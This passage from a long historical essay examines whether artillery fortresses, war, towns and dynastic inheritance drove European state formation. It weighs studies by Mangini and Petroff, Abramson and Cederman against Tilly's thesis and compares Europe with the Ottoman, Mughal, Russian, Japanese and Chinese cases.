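But walls were only part of the Dutch defense. Haarlem held out for seven months in 1572–73 behind mostly old fortifications. Leiden survived in 1574 because the rebels broke the dikes and sent a relief fleet across the flooded fields. England and France sent help at various times, and unpaid Spanish soldiers mutinied repeatedly.

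The Dutch Republic was also small in area, but trade gave it far more revenue per square kilometer than most kingdoms had, so it could survive with less land. Its survival is therefore weak evidence that fortresses could save a small state with an ordinary income.

### Walls without enough soldiers

Siena, an Italian city-republic, had much less money. It began building modern fortifications in 1553, when its larger neighbor Florence threatened it. According to Mangini and Petroff, the city finished its new walls before the enemy arrived but could not afford enough mercenaries to defend them. The siege lasted from January 1554 to April 1555, so their statement that Siena surrendered quickly is misleading. A French-backed army outside the city lost the battle of Marciano in August 1554. After that, nobody could break the blockade, and hunger forced Siena to surrender. Philip II granted the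 city to the ruler of Florence in 1557.

Antwerp was one of the richest cities in Europe when it began to modernize its walls in 1542, but Mangini and Petroff report that the cost permanently strained its finances and made it harder to defend during the religious conflicts of the 1560s. The walls later kept the Spanish from storming the city, but in 1584 a Spanish army blockaded it and closed its trade route, the river Scheldt, with a fortified bridge. Antwerp surrendered after more than a year.

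In another essay in Rogers's collection, Thomas Arnold argued that the new fortifications could strengthen a minor dynasty as well as a great one. His example was the Gonzaga family between 1530 and 1630. They ruled the small duchy of Mantua and, from 1536, the separate territory of Montferrat, where they built a huge citadel at Casale. They kept both territories for nearly a century, though Spanish-ruled Milan was next door.

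The position of the Gonzaga dukes of Mantua collapsed when the main line of the family died out in 1627. France supported one claimant, while Spain and the emperor opposed him. An imperial army besieged Mantua, defeated the Venetian force that came to help, and sacked the city in 1630. Casale withstood two Spanish sieges because French armies came to relieve it. The French-backed claimant kept the duchy, but French troops stayed in Casale.

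The different fates of Mantua and Casale support an objection to the idea that fortresses protected weak states. Parrott, in *The Utility of Fortifications in Early Modern Europe*, argues that historians have taken boasts about impregnable fortresses at face value. A fortress could delay an enemy, but it needed a field army to lift the siege. The rulers of minor states built fortresses to look powerful and raise the standing of their dynasties without paying for such an army, which cost much more.

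In Parrott's view, these citadels made the Italian princes less independent. A strong fortress with a weak owner tempted both France and Spain, so they put their own garrisons into the citadels, often because each feared that the other would do so first. The princes could then no longer play one power off against the other.

Besides Casale, Parrott examines Pinerolo, which belonged to the dukes of Savoy, and Piacenza, which belonged to the Farnese family. Duke Pier Luigi Farnese had just begun his citadel at Piacenza when conspirators murdered him in 1547 and Charles V's troops occupied the city. Philip II returned Piacenza to the family in 1556 but kept a Spanish garrison in the citadel until 1585. French and Spanish interests clashed in all three places, so a prince in a less contested region might have built a citadel without attracting attention.

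### Did fortresses make armies larger?

Parker argued that fortresses also drove up the size of armies, because attackers needed more men to surround them. The geometry makes this plausible. Suppose a round town has a radius of one kilometer and its guns keep besiegers one kilometer from its walls. The besiegers' ring is about 12.6 kilometers long. If new outworks push them back another kilometer, the ring grows to 18.8 kilometers. At 500 men per kilometer, the attacker needs about 9,400 men instead of 6,300.

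The historian John Lynn checked this argument against French sieges between 1445 and 1715. He found that besieging forces had grown much less than the French army as a whole. A commander could hold a few strongpoints and keep the rest of his men in reserve instead of spreading them evenly around the fortress. Garrisons are a more likely connection between fortresses and larger armies, because a state with a hundred fortresses has to keep soldiers in all of them, whether or not anyone attacks.

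Kingra (1993), in *The Trace Italienne and the military revolution during the Eighty Years War*, examined this question for the Low Countries, where garrisons absorbed much of each side's manpower. According to a Spanish tally from 1639, more than 33,000 of the army's 77,000 men were in garrisons, spread over 208 places. A small state had to pay for garrisons every year, in addition to paying for the walls.

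### Why leagues of towns struggled

Towns that could not pay for both walls and soldiers might have shared the cost with their neighbors. Mangini and Petroff argue that a territorial state could do this much more easily than a league of independent towns. They begin with the savings from defending only the border.

Suppose towns lie on a square grid and only those on the edge need modern walls. A block of 25 towns has 16 on the edge, while a block of 100 has only 36. If all the towns in a block share the cost equally, each pays for 64 percent of a wall in the smaller block and 36 percent in the larger one. A town on its own pays for a whole wall.

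These savings depend on enemies not marching past the border towns. Mangini and Petroff think they seldom could, because invaders wanted the wealth and supplies inside the towns and defenders could use the towns as bases for a counterattack.

A league would have to persuade its members to pay for walls in other towns. Interior towns could free-ride, and a rich one might prefer to spend its money on its own wall. A border town has little reason to build more than it needs for its own safety. Allies who expect to deal with each other for decades can deter cheating by threatening to punish it later, but that threat is weaker against a town that may be conquered next year. A king can tax the interior and build on the border whether or not the towns agree.

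The Dutch Republic, which was part league and part state, had some of these problems. Delft stopped its rival, The Hague, from building walls for fear that it would become too powerful. When Spanish troops approached, Delft suggested burning The Hague down so that they could not occupy it. In Switzerland, Catholic and Protestant members of the confederacy went to war with each other in 1529 and 1531.

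The Swiss confederacy lasted until 1798 and the Dutch Republic until 1795, although Mangini and Petroff count the Swiss among the leagues that failed. Quarrels made their defense less efficient but did not destroy them. The Hanseatic League is a better example of failure. Its members were scattered along the coasts of northern Europe, so they had no common border to fortify.

### Evidence from more than 6,000 towns

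Mangini and Petroff tested their theory on a map by the German historian Heinz Stoob, which records the fortifications of 6,378 towns between central France and the Polish-Russian border. The map leaves out the British Isles, western France and nearly all of Italy, where engineers developed the artillery fortress. The study dates from 2022, and Petroff still listed it as a draft in *Historical Political Economy* in 2026.

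Stoob's map distinguishes six types of fortification and four periods of construction, the last from 1450 to 1800. Only bastions and the simpler, earth-reinforced walls called bulwarks could certainly withstand cannon. The map shows 498 of these from all periods, so at most 8 percent of the towns ever had one.

Mangini and Petroff first compared how close older and newer fortifications were to borders. They divided each town's distance from the nearest border by its distance from the center of its state, so a town 50 kilometers from the border and 100 kilometers from the center scores 0.5. After adjusting for location, terrain, farmland, rivers, coasts and Roman roads, they found that the typical score was about 64 percent lower for fortifications built after 1450 than for earlier ones.

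Their method may exaggerate this change. The map gives only broad dates, so they used each town's lowest score in each period. Because the last period is the longest, borders had more time to pass close to a town. Comparing fortifications built after 1450 with each other avoids this problem, and the differences are smaller. Fortifications that could resist cannon scored about 29 percent lower than simpler walls, and bastions scored about 33 percent lower than bulwarks.

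France fits the pattern. Before gunpowder, French towns in the interior were as likely to have strong walls as those near the border. France later concentrated construction along its expanding eastern border, where the engineer Vauban planned a double line of fortresses for Louis XIV. The French often captured towns with outdated walls and then modernized them. When they took Dole, they gained new fortifications that the Spanish were still building.

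For the second test, Mangini and Petroff divided the map into cells about 55 kilometers from north to south and measured how much border disappeared in each. The average cell lost 49 kilometers of border between 1190 and 1450, and 87 kilometers between 1450 and 1790. Because the second period was longer, the loss per century rose by only about a third. Until 1600, cells that eventually got a cannon-resistant wall lost about as much border as the others. After 1600, they lost substantially more than the others, especially during and after the Thirty Years' War of 1618–48.

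The gap therefore appeared at least 75 years after the artillery fortress did. Mangini and Petroff explain the delay by arguing that towns gave up their independence only when they faced a serious threat, and that the Thirty Years' War was the first to threaten nearly all of them. But war could also have caused both the fortress building and the border changes, if rulers built fortresses where they expected fighting and the fighting then moved the borders.

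Another weakness of the consolidation measure is that it includes border shifts between two large states. For example, France and Spain fought repeatedly over the town of Gravelines, and each improved its fortifications. Any shift of more than ten kilometers in the border there would count as consolidation, even if no small polity had disappeared.

The third test uses limestone, which builders needed for blocks and mortar and which was expensive to move overland. Being near limestone should therefore have made a town more likely to build walls if it paid for them itself, and should have mattered less if the state paid. The estimates fit this prediction, but the effect is tiny. Before 1450, a town 38 kilometers from limestone was about one percentage point less likely to build a stone wall than a town 1.3 kilometers away.

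This small difference disappeared after 1450. But far fewer towns built stone walls in the later period, so the difference would probably have shrunk even without help from states. The three tests support reasonably well the claim that states concentrated modern fortifications near their borders, but give much weaker support to the claim that the cost of those fortifications caused small polities to disappear.

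### Why large states gained more than small ones

The new fortresses could restore the defender's advantage without restoring the independence that minor lords had enjoyed behind castle walls. In the invented example below, a great power can spend 200 units a year attacking a neighbor that has no allies. The last column shows the minimum yearly revenue the neighbor needs to hold out.

| Defenses available | Yearly cost of the walls | Units the attacker needs to overcome one unit of soldiers | Minimum revenue |
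|---|---|---|---|
| High walls, before effective cannon | Negligible | 10 | 20 |
| High walls, after effective cannon | Negligible | 1 | 200 |
| Artillery fortress | 60 | 3 | 127 |

The fortress reduces the minimum revenue a polity needs from 200 units to 127, but that is still more than six times the minimum before cannon. A second great power with a revenue of 200 units can pay for a fortress and spend the remaining 140 on soldiers. The attacker would then need 420 units to defeat it, more than twice what he has.

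A city with a revenue of 80 is worse off if it builds the fortress. It then has only 20 units left for soldiers, which an attacker can overcome with 60. If the city spent everything on soldiers, the attacker would need 80. A defensive technology can therefore preserve a system of several great powers and still eliminate small states within it.

A rich enough city could still pay for both walls and soldiers, which is how Mangini and Petroff explain why some small states survived for so long. The republic of Lucca, a silk-trading city west of Florence, spent more than a century building bastioned walls around itself. It remained independent until French troops arrived in 1799. No army besieged the finished walls, so nobody knows whether Lucca could have defended them.

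## Did European states actually grow larger, and was war the cause?

Lucca was one of many small states that lasted until the wars of the French Revolution, long after cannon, fortresses and standing armies had made defense more expensive. Their survival fits poorly with the best-known account of how modern states formed. The sociologist Charles Tilly wrote in 1975 that "war made the state, and the state made war," and he developed the argument in *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990). Political scientists have since tested it on the same maps of Europe's borders and reached opposite conclusions.

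### Tilly's argument and his counts

Tilly argued that rulers who needed money for war stopped governing through nobles and other intermediaries and began to tax and recruit their subjects directly. He thought most of this change came after the French Revolution. He also argued that as war became more expensive, large states could pay for it more easily and absorbed states that could not. *War Did Make States* (Cederman, Galano Toro and colleagues, 2023) cites his estimate that Europe had about 200 states in 1500 and as few as 25 in 1918.

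Counts of European states depend heavily on what the historian accepts as a state. *The Emergence of European States* (Merchants and Mechanics, 2018), which draws on Tilly, gives 80 to 500 states for 1490 and about 30 for 1890. *A Millennium of European State Formation* (Stuurman, 1995) gives more than 1,000 polities for the tenth century. These figures do not form a single series, because one count may include a lord with one castle while another excludes him.

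Tilly expected regions to follow different paths. He thought merchants tended to produce small city-states where trade was strong, while larger states formed where landlords controlled the economy. A third type, which combined a king's army with the wealth of cities, eventually prevailed. Under his theory, small, rich states could therefore survive for a long time before losing, and the dispute is partly about when they lost.

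### Which places count as states?

Medieval Europe had few clear borders, and many rulers owed loyalty to someone else while running their own affairs. Abramson (2016), in *The Economic Origins of the Territorial State*, counts a territory as a separate state if it has its own ruler, can tax, and is not occupied by a foreign power. Lübeck enters his data in 1226, when it gained the right to collect taxes and tolls. Brittany counts as a state until the French crown absorbed it, even though its dukes were vassals of the French king. All the lands ruled by the head of a dynasty count as one state, even if they were far apart.

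Abramson began with two digital atlases and used older maps to add the small principalities, church lands and towns that they left out. For example, the atlases had missed a series of changes in the county of Nassau, in western Germany. Two brothers divided it along the river Lahn in 1255, and the northern half split into three in 1303. One of those three parts conquered another in 1328 and the third in 1394.

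In the finished data, which run from 1100 to 1790, the average state grew from about 33,000 square kilometers in 1400 to about 71,000 in 1790. The median state shrank from about 15,100 square kilometers in 1100 to about 290 in 1790, the area of a square 17 kilometers on a side.

Abramson concludes that the military revolution did not make the typical state larger. His figures support that, but they do not show that anything after 1450 made the typical state shrink. The average and the median start from different dates, and the number of states was already rising before the early thirteenth century, when Europeans had no cannon.

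Many of the smallest states belonged to the Holy Roman Empire, a loose union of German and neighboring lands under an elected emperor. Abramson counts nearly all of them as independent because they taxed their own people and made their own alliances. But a state can meet his conditions without being able to defend itself. A small abbey might survive because the emperor protected it, or because each of its larger neighbors would object if another seized it. The low median is therefore good evidence that small polities were common, but much weaker evidence that the minimum viable size was low.

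### How the typical state can shrink while territory becomes concentrated

Cederman and colleagues used Abramson's borders but preferred a different measure, *territorial concentration*. This is the probability that two randomly chosen places in a region belong to the same state, and it equals the sum of the squares of each state's share of the land.

In a hypothetical region, ten states each hold 10 percent of the land. One then takes half the land of each of the others, so it has 55 percent and the other nine have 5 percent each.

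| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Number of states | 10 | 10 |
| Mean share of the land | 10% | 10% |
| Median share of the land | 10% | 5% |
| Territorial concentration | 0.10 | 0.325 |

Concentration rises from 10 × 0.1² = 0.10 to 0.55² + 9 × 0.05² = 0.325. The median size falls by half, which on its own would suggest that states had become smaller, although one ruler now holds more than half of the land. The number of states and their average size stay the same.

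Cederman and colleagues count 263 European states in 1490 and 215 in 1790, a fall of only 18 percent. Over the same period, territorial concentration rose from 0.09 to 0.23, roughly equivalent to going from eleven states of equal size to between four and five. If Tilly's figure of 25 states in 1918 is even roughly comparable, most of the decline in the number of states came after 1790.

The fall from 263 to 215 states would have raised the average size by only about 22 percent if their total area had stayed the same. Abramson's average more than doubled from 1400 to 1790, so the increase probably also reflects states that disappeared before 1490 and expansion into land that no state had held.

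Because the concentration index squares each share, it depends heavily on the largest states. The part of modern Russia west of the Urals covers almost 40 percent of Europe, and a state of that size adds about 0.15 to the index by itself. Russia gained much of this land between 1490 and 1790, so its growth probably accounts for a large part of the increase. The index also rose steeply in the early sixteenth century, when Charles V gained his scattered lands through inheritance rather than war. Abramson's rule about shared rulers counts them as a single state.

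### Which states disappeared?

Abramson found that large states disappeared faster than small ones, the opposite of what we would expect if new weapons had raised the minimum viable size. Among states that had already lasted 100 years, one at the 75th percentile of size was about a third less likely to survive the next period than one at the 25th percentile. When he let the effect of size vary between 50-year or 100-year periods, no period differed significantly from the average, including those that historians associate with the military revolution. This test could miss a modest change, but it probably would have detected a sudden collapse of small states.

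States in these data can disappear without losing a war. Two large kingdoms may merge through a marriage, as Castile and Aragon did, and if one clearly absorbs the other, the absorbed kingdom counts as having disappeared. Cederman and colleagues therefore analyzed states at war and states at peace separately. They found that smaller states were more likely to disappear in wartime, while larger states were more likely to disappear in peacetime, as Abramson had found for the whole period.

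This largely reconciles the two studies, but it does not show that war was a major reason states disappeared, since war by itself was only weakly associated with disappearance. The wartime advantage of large states also seems to have come mainly from land they had taken in earlier wars, so size alone may have offered little protection to a kingdom that had grown by inheritance.

### Who gained land in wars?

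To find out how states acquired territory, Cederman and colleagues compared maps at five-year intervals and recorded which state had gained land from which. They matched these transfers to 346 wars between states from 1490 to 1790. They counted land as a war gain if the two states had fought on opposite sides during or just before the transfer. They counted other transfers between states as peaceful gains and put land that no state had previously held in its own category.

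| State | How it expanded between 1490 and 1790 |
|---|---|
| Prussia | Mostly by war from the mid-seventeenth century, including the rich province of Silesia |
| France | Somewhat more in peace than in war, including Corsica, which it bought from Genoa |
| Habsburg Empire | Much early growth by marriage, later large conquests from the Ottomans |
| Russia | Mostly by war after the mid-sixteenth century, along with large unclaimed areas |

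All four were successful for most of this period, so we cannot infer from them how war affected states in general. In a statistical analysis of every state, Cederman and colleagues found that larger states gained more land than smaller ones, and that the difference was much greater in wartime. States that had gained land in earlier wars also gained more in later ones. But when they compared each state only with itself at other times, the effect of earlier war gains became too small to distinguish from zero.

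Losses in war fit Tilly's theory less well. Large states lost more than small ones, partly because they had more to lose, although the theory implies that small states should have lost the most. Past losses did not clearly predict further losses either.

The results were stronger for pairs of states. When two states fought, the larger tended to take land from the smaller, and took more when the difference in size was greater. Earlier war gains by one state and earlier war losses by the other were both associated with larger transfers of land. The effect of earlier gains mostly remained in comparisons of each pair with itself over time. Neither leaving out Russia and Prussia nor controlling for the share of each state's people who lived in towns changed the results much.

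This analysis has more than three million observations, but that number overstates the amount of evidence. The observations come from pairing a few hundred states with each other in every five-year period, and in nearly all of them no land changed hands.

Conquest can pay for further conquest, as it did for Qin. During the Thirty Years' War, Sweden took so much from the parts of Germany it occupied that it hardly needed to raise taxes at home. Frederick the Great's Prussia later drew on Silesia in the same way. By contrast, a ruler who acquired a province by treaty often had to promise it self-government, which limited how much he could take from it.

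Rulers also chose their wars. States that were large or had already gained land by fighting were more likely to start wars, and the side that started a war usually gained territory. Some of the association between war and growth may therefore come from strong states attacking neighbors they expected to beat. Cederman and colleagues say they cannot isolate a single direction of causation, and Tilly's own slogan describes causation in both directions.

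Classifying transfers of land as wartime or peaceful can also hide the effect of military power. A weak state may give up land because it expects to lose a war, and the transfer then looks peaceful. In 1772, for example, Austria took a large piece of Poland without a war between the two. Cederman and colleagues think that counting such threats would strengthen the case for Tilly.

### Did rich towns keep states small?

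Abramson thinks differences in trade and urban growth explain the map of Europe better than changes in warfare do. Before the French Revolution, a rich city could hire an army instead of raising one from its own people. Genoa raised 40,000 men in 1295, while by one estimate the French army had 14,000 at the end of the Hundred Years' War. Venice's revenue in the fifteenth century was 60 percent higher than France's and more than double England's.

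These comparisons somewhat overstate the cities' strength, because the two armies are more than 150 years apart and the English held much of France for part of the fifteenth century. By the late eighteenth century, most great powers had professional standing armies, so a city could no longer match them by hiring soldiers for a season.

Cities could also combine their forces, though this worked poorly in battle. In 1385 the Swabian League, an alliance of southern German towns, raised more than 12,000 foot soldiers and 1,200 cavalry. Three years later it lost to a smaller army at Döffingen, partly because about forty commissioners from the towns had to agree on tactical moves.

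Earlier scholars had noticed that small states clustered where towns did. The political scientist Stein Rokkan described a belt of cities through the middle of Europe and argued that no ruler there could subdue so many rich towns. Spruyt added that townspeople used their wealth to bargain for independence, especially from the Holy Roman Emperor. Abramson's maps show that states kept multiplying and shrinking in this belt, which runs from the Low Countries through the Rhineland to northern Italy. In the rest of Europe, the number of states leveled off in the thirteenth century and began to fall in the early fifteenth, and their average size began to rise in the early sixteenth.

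To test whether towns caused this fragmentation, Abramson divided Europe into squares of 10,000 square kilometers and found that squares with more townspeople had more states. But independence may have helped towns grow, or something else may have encouraged both towns and small states. He therefore needed something that affected the number of states only through its effect on towns, and he chose slow changes in temperature.

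Wheat and similar cereals grow best at certain temperatures. When the climate in a square moved closer to the best temperature, its farms could feed more people who did not farm, and its towns could grow. Abramson used temperature to predict each square's urban population, then used only the predicted population to explain the number of states. This method, which economists call instrumental variables, removes the effect of states on towns, because a new city-state does not change the temperature.

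Abramson's equation uses the logarithm of urban population. If the logarithm is natural, as is usual in such work, doubling a square's urban population adds between about 0.26 and 0.61 of a state. Abramson reports between about 0.4 and 0.9, which slightly misreads the equation. The effect is still large, because some squares had dozens of times the average urban population.

The method works only if temperature affected states through towns. But good harvests could also have enriched country lords, who could then afford stronger castles. Abramson answers that grain was too expensive to move far, so a larger surplus would have gone mostly to nearby towns and increased their population. He calculates that his result would remain statistically significant even if temperature had a direct effect on states of up to 36 percent of the estimated effect of towns.

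It is less clear how towns produced small states. Abramson used textile and metal production as a rough sign that merchants and manufacturers were present, and that measure accounted for about 40 percent of the effect. Walls may account for some of the rest, since a region with many towns has many places to besiege. The higher revenue of urban regions may also have contributed, which fits Mangini and Petroff's explanation of why some rich cities survived.

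War and towns could also strengthen the same states. Karaman and Pamuk collected revenue figures for Europe's leading states and found that both wars and urban economies increased government revenue. Their evidence doesn't cover territory, but it gives scholars reason to doubt that they must choose between war and towns as causes. *Political Geography and Pre-Industrial Development*, by Cervellati, Lazzaroni and colleagues, instead derives the number, size and borders of polities from competition between ruling elites, and predicts where city-states appear and later give way to territorial states.

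### Marriage, inheritance and the Church

Tilly asked why the number of states fell. Gorski and Sharma (2017) argue in *Beyond the Tilly Thesis: “Family Values” and State Formation in Latin Christendom* that families mattered more than conquest. Many medieval rulers divided their land among their sons, as the counts of Nassau did. If every ruler in a family leaves his land to two sons, one county becomes 32 after five generations. Under primogeniture, the eldest son inherits everything, so the county stays whole, and a marriage between two heirs can join it to another. Gorski and Sharma count twelve dynasties in 1300 and five in 1610.

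In their account, monarchs were trying to extend the family line, and larger territories were mostly a side effect. Inheritance explains Charles V's empire much better than guns do. It also explains why rulers sometimes held lands that made little military sense, such as provinces hundreds of kilometers apart with an enemy between them.

But heirs often needed an army to enforce their claims. When the Portuguese royal line died out in 1580, Philip II of Spain claimed the throne through his mother and sent troops to take it. Distance and, after the Reformation, religion also limited whom a monarch could marry. Cederman and colleagues point out that many royal marriages were part of peace treaties, and that conquest may partly explain the fall in the number of dynasties. Even so, their figures for France and the early Habsburgs leave a substantial role for growth without fighting.

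Territories that shared a ruler did not always become a unified state. Friedeburg's *From universal Christianity to the sovereign western state* describes the "spectacular expansion of dynastic agglomerates" in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, but says that it did not bring powerful centralized states. Portugal kept its own laws and government under the Spanish kings and broke away in 1640. A map that gives each ruler one color shows Spain growing in 1580 and shrinking in 1640, although the king had much less control over Portugal than over Castile. A post on Duck of Minerva, an international relations blog, argues that Tilly overestimated early modern rulers' ability to coerce their subjects and was wrong to call what they ruled "states."

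The political scientist Anna Grzymala-Busse points to an older cause, the medieval Church. As Cederman and colleagues summarize her view, war was less central to the development of states than Tilly assumed, and sometimes interrupted their expansion. The Church could weaken central rulers or strengthen them. From the eleventh to the thirteenth century, popes and emperors fought over Church appointments and control of Italy, and princes and towns gained independence as each side sought allies. Meanwhile, literate clergy helped the kings of France and England build courts and keep tax records. This could explain why Germany and Italy were already fragmented when effective siege cannon arrived, and why some kings already had governments that could pay for them. It does less to explain why concentration more than doubled between 1490 and 1790.

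### War can make states larger without new weapons

Even if war explains much of the increase in the size of European states, new weapons may not. The data Cederman and colleagues used record who fought and who gained land, but not what weapons the armies had. Kings had conquered their neighbors with spears and bows for thousands of years, and a large state can beat a small one that has the same guns.

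The association between war and expansion appears in every century from 1400 to 1790 and tends to strengthen over time. Better weapons could have produced this pattern, but so could the accumulated gains of earlier conquests or the growing importance of money that Gennaioli and Voth found in battles after 1650.

A better test would compare similar regions that adopted a weapon at different times, as Turchin and colleagues did with cavalry. Siege cannon are harder to study this way because they spread across western Europe within a few decades. Abramson's survival analysis comes closest to a test of the military revolution, and it counts against the idea that new weapons eliminated small states across Europe as a whole. His figures for regions outside the urban belt fit that idea better, because the number of states there began to fall in the early fifteenth century. But sieges in France did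 not become much shorter until the 1440s, so cannon can hardly have started the decline, though they may have sped it up.

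## Why did gunpowder not unite Europe, when large empires formed in Asia?

By 1650 three Muslim dynasties, the Ottomans around the eastern Mediterranean, the Safavids in Iran and the Mughals in India, had cannon and each ruled more than two million square kilometers. Europe's kings had cannon too, and siege cannon had spread quickly in western Europe, but none of these kings ruled most of the continent.

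The historian Marshall Hodgson called the three Asian states "gunpowder empires." McNeill, in *The Age of Gunpowder Empires, 1450-1800*, developed the phrase into a general explanation. After a defeat, a provincial lord had been able to take refuge behind his walls, until mobile siege guns made them unsafe. Few lords could afford such guns, so a ruler who monopolized them could turn a victory in the field into lasting control.

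McNeill thinks Europe narrowly avoided unification because no ruler gained a monopoly on artillery before engineers developed the artillery fortress. The best gunmakers of the 1470s worked in the Low Countries for Charles the Bold of Burgundy. After he died in 1477, France and the Habsburgs divided his lands and gunmakers between them. McNeill speculates that a single ruler who had kept all the gunmakers for a generation might have dominated the continent.

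But such a monopoly was unlikely, because gunmakers moved around too much. The Ottomans hired Christian cannon founders, the first Mughal emperor hired Ottoman and Persian gunners, and Portuguese deserters took firearms to employers in India. Even a ruler who held every workshop in the Low Countries would have had trouble keeping the workers there.

### The Ottomans won their largest gains in open battle

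Gábor Ágoston, a specialist on the Ottoman army, reviews recent research in *Global Military Transformations*, edited by Black (2023). He thinks the term "gunpowder empire" exaggerates the importance of weapons, although he rates Ottoman gunnery highly. The imperial foundry in Constantinople cast hundreds of cannon a year, and the empire made all the cannon and gunpowder it needed until well into the eighteenth century.

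The Ottomans expanded most between 1500 and 1550, in large part by winning four battles in open country. At Chaldiran in 1514, they defeated a Safavid army that used no firearms, but only about half of the 10,000 janissaries, the sultan's standing infantry, carried guns. The Ottomans also had twice as many men, and the Safavid shah let them finish a fortified line of wagons before he ordered his cavalry to charge it.

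The Mamluks, who ruled Egypt and Syria, had dozens of field guns when they met the Ottomans in 1516. The Ottomans won after one of the Mamluk governors changed sides and the Mamluk sultan died during the battle. The next year, outside Cairo, the Ottoman sultan learned where the Mamluks had placed their guns and went around them. Firearms helped the Ottomans in all these battles, but McNeill's mechanism depends on sieges, and Aleppo and Damascus surrendered without a siege after the Mamluks' first defeat.

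McNeill also attributes the sultan's control of his provinces to his infantry, gunners and governors, who were legally his slaves. Officials took them mostly from Christian villages in the Balkans. These slaves had no estates or local followers of their own. Provincial cavalrymen reported for duty every year partly because they knew that the sultan's household army of slaves could crush a revolt.

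Distance limited the Ottoman Empire more than a shortage of guns did. Its army gathered in spring and had to disperse in the fall, so when it reached Vienna in 1529, without its heaviest guns, it had only a few weeks to take the city. Later sultans also had to besiege artillery fortresses on the Hungarian frontier. By Ágoston's count, the Ottomans were at war in 21 of the years between 1500 and 1550, when they took Syria, Egypt, Iraq and much of Hungary. They were at war in 86 years of the next century, and by its end they had given up most of Hungary.

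### Safavid and Mughal rulers relied on cavalry

The first Safavid shah, Isma'il, conquered Iran with tribal cavalrymen who revered him as a religious leader. He lost at Chaldiran but kept most of his empire. The court did not build up a large force of artillery and musketeers until the reign of Abbas I (1587–1629), more than eighty years after the empire was founded. Abbas used this force to control the tribal chiefs and to take land from the Ottomans. McNeill concedes that perhaps the Safavid empire should not count as a gunpowder empire.

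Babur, the founder of the Mughal empire, used guns from the start. At Panipat in 1526 he placed cannon and men with matchlocks (muskets fired by a burning cord) behind a line of wagons, with cavalry on the wings, as the Ottomans had done at Chaldiran. The victory gave him much of northern India. Panipat, like Chaldiran, was a battle rather than a siege.

Pratyay Nath, in another chapter of Black's collection, argues that cannon were of little use to the Mughals in sieges. Many Indian forts stood on steep hills or in forests, and much of the interior had no navigable rivers, so armies had to drag their cannon overland. A court painting of the siege of Ranthambhor in 1569 shows laborers and bullocks hauling one up a hillside. Rulers on the Deccan plateau, in the south, responded to cannon by raising their walls, whereas Italian engineers lowered theirs. The Deccan rulers also mounted guns on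 tall platforms inside their forts to increase the guns' range, so the garrison could hit besiegers before they set up close to the walls.

Douglas Streusand made a related argument in *The Formation of the Mughal Empire* (1989). The Mughals could take almost any fort if they spent enough time and money on trenches, tunnels and guns. Both sides knew this, so they had good reason to bargain. A local ruler who submitted could often keep his land and receive a rank in the emperor's service.

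From the 1570s the emperor Akbar held the Mughal empire together with a system of ranks. Each commander's rank was a number that fixed his salary and how many horsemen he had to supply. Most commanders drew their pay from the taxes of a district, and the emperor moved them to a different district every few years so that they could not build up local power. Some nobles rebelled in 1580, and Akbar had to make concessions.

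Siege guns strengthened the Mughal center, but cheap muskets made the countryside harder to hold because they armed people the emperor did not control. Village blacksmiths could make matchlocks from local iron, and peasants who had hired themselves out as archers switched to muskets. Sikh and Baluchi communities later used muskets to resist the state.

McNeill still credits siege guns with extending Mughal rule over almost all of India. He says only one earlier empire had managed this, and that empire had no cannon.

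### Muscovy and Japan

Russia fits McNeill's thesis better than India does. The grand dukes of Moscow could carry cannon to nearly every important town by river barge, or by sleigh in winter. McNeill argues that Ivan III, who ruled from 1462 to 1505, absorbed the other Russian principalities because he controlled the only mobile siege guns in the region.

Cannon played a limited part in Russia's conquests. Ivan III defeated Novgorod, his largest Russian rival, in a field battle in 1471, then blockaded the city in the winter of 1477–78 until it surrendered. Many of Tver's nobles went over to him before he took the city in 1485. Gunpowder mattered more in 1552, when Ivan IV bombarded the Tatar city of Kazan and blew up parts of its walls with mines. Most of Russia's later growth in area came in Siberia, where there were few walls to break. Small bands of fur traders and frontiersmen crossed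 it and reached the Pacific in the 1630s.

Japan is a harder case for the thesis, because guns spread to many rival lords and the country united anyway. Portuguese travelers brought handguns in 1543, when regional warlords had divided Japan among themselves. Local swordsmiths copied the guns so quickly that the weapons affected battles by the 1560s. In 1575 the warlord Oda Nobunaga used massed gunners to defeat a famous cavalry army at Nagashino. McNeill puts the number of gunners at 10,000, though other accounts give 3,000 or fewer.

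Nobunaga's successor, Toyotomi Hideyoshi, finished the conquest in 1590 by surrounding the castle of Odawara for about three months with perhaps 200,000 men. Many of them served lords who had submitted to him and kept some of their land. Japanese builders had by then begun to set castles on thick, sloping bases of earth and stone, which the small local cannon could not easily damage. Hideyoshi won because his coalition had become far larger than any other.

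Unification let Japan's rulers create a monopoly of guns, whereas in McNeill's general account the monopoly comes first and lets a ruler unite a country. The Tokugawa shoguns, the military rulers who took power after Hideyoshi's death, began to restrict gunmaking in 1607 and controlled nearly all of it by 1625.

### Why early cannon failed against Chinese walls

The Chinese invented gunpowder and had guns by about 1290, but unlike Europeans, they did not develop large siege cannon. McNeill argues that Chinese governments mostly defended walls against nomads, who had no walls of their own. Metal was also scarce, and civilian officials did not want generals to have powerful armies.

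Tonio Andrade offers a different explanation in *The Gunpowder Age* (2016). European town walls of the fourteenth century were commonly about two meters thick, while the walls of major Chinese cities could be 10 to 20 meters thick at the base. Chinese builders rammed earth between sloping faces of brick or stone, and the earth absorbed the impact of cannonballs, as it later did in Italy's artillery fortresses. Since early cannon could not break such walls, Chinese gunmakers had little reason to build bigger guns and concentrated on weapons for killing people.

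The civil wars of the 1350s and 1360s favor Andrade's explanation. Chinese armies with guns were attacking Chinese cities, so they had strong reason to want better siege weapons. Yet Zhu Yuanzhang's guns could not reliably breach city walls, and he needed about ten months to take Suzhou. He still won the wars, uniting China and founding the Ming dynasty in 1368.

Strong walls let the defenders of a single Chinese city hold out for months, but they did not keep China divided. In peacetime, most Chinese cities belonged to the state and had appointed magistrates, an arrangement that went back to the counties of Qin. European castles and walled towns more often belonged to people with a claim to rule there. A magistrate with a three-year posting had less to gain from independence than a hereditary count.

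### Did geography keep Europe divided?

The geographer Jared Diamond argued in the 1990s that mountains, forests and an indented coastline prevented anyone from uniting Europe, whereas China had fewer internal barriers. The economic historian Philip Hoffman objected that China is more mountainous. More than 33 percent of its traditional farming region lies above 1,000 meters, compared with about 6 percent of Europe.

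Fernández-Villaverde, Koyama and colleagues (2023) tested Diamond's idea with a simulation in *The Fractured-Land Hypothesis*. They divided the world into small hexagons and gave each one its actual terrain, climate and farm productivity. Neighboring states sometimes fight over a hexagon. Which side annexes land, if either does, depends on their resources and how difficult the terrain is. Territories can also secede. Because chance affects the wars, the researchers ran the simulation many times and measured how often large states formed in each region.

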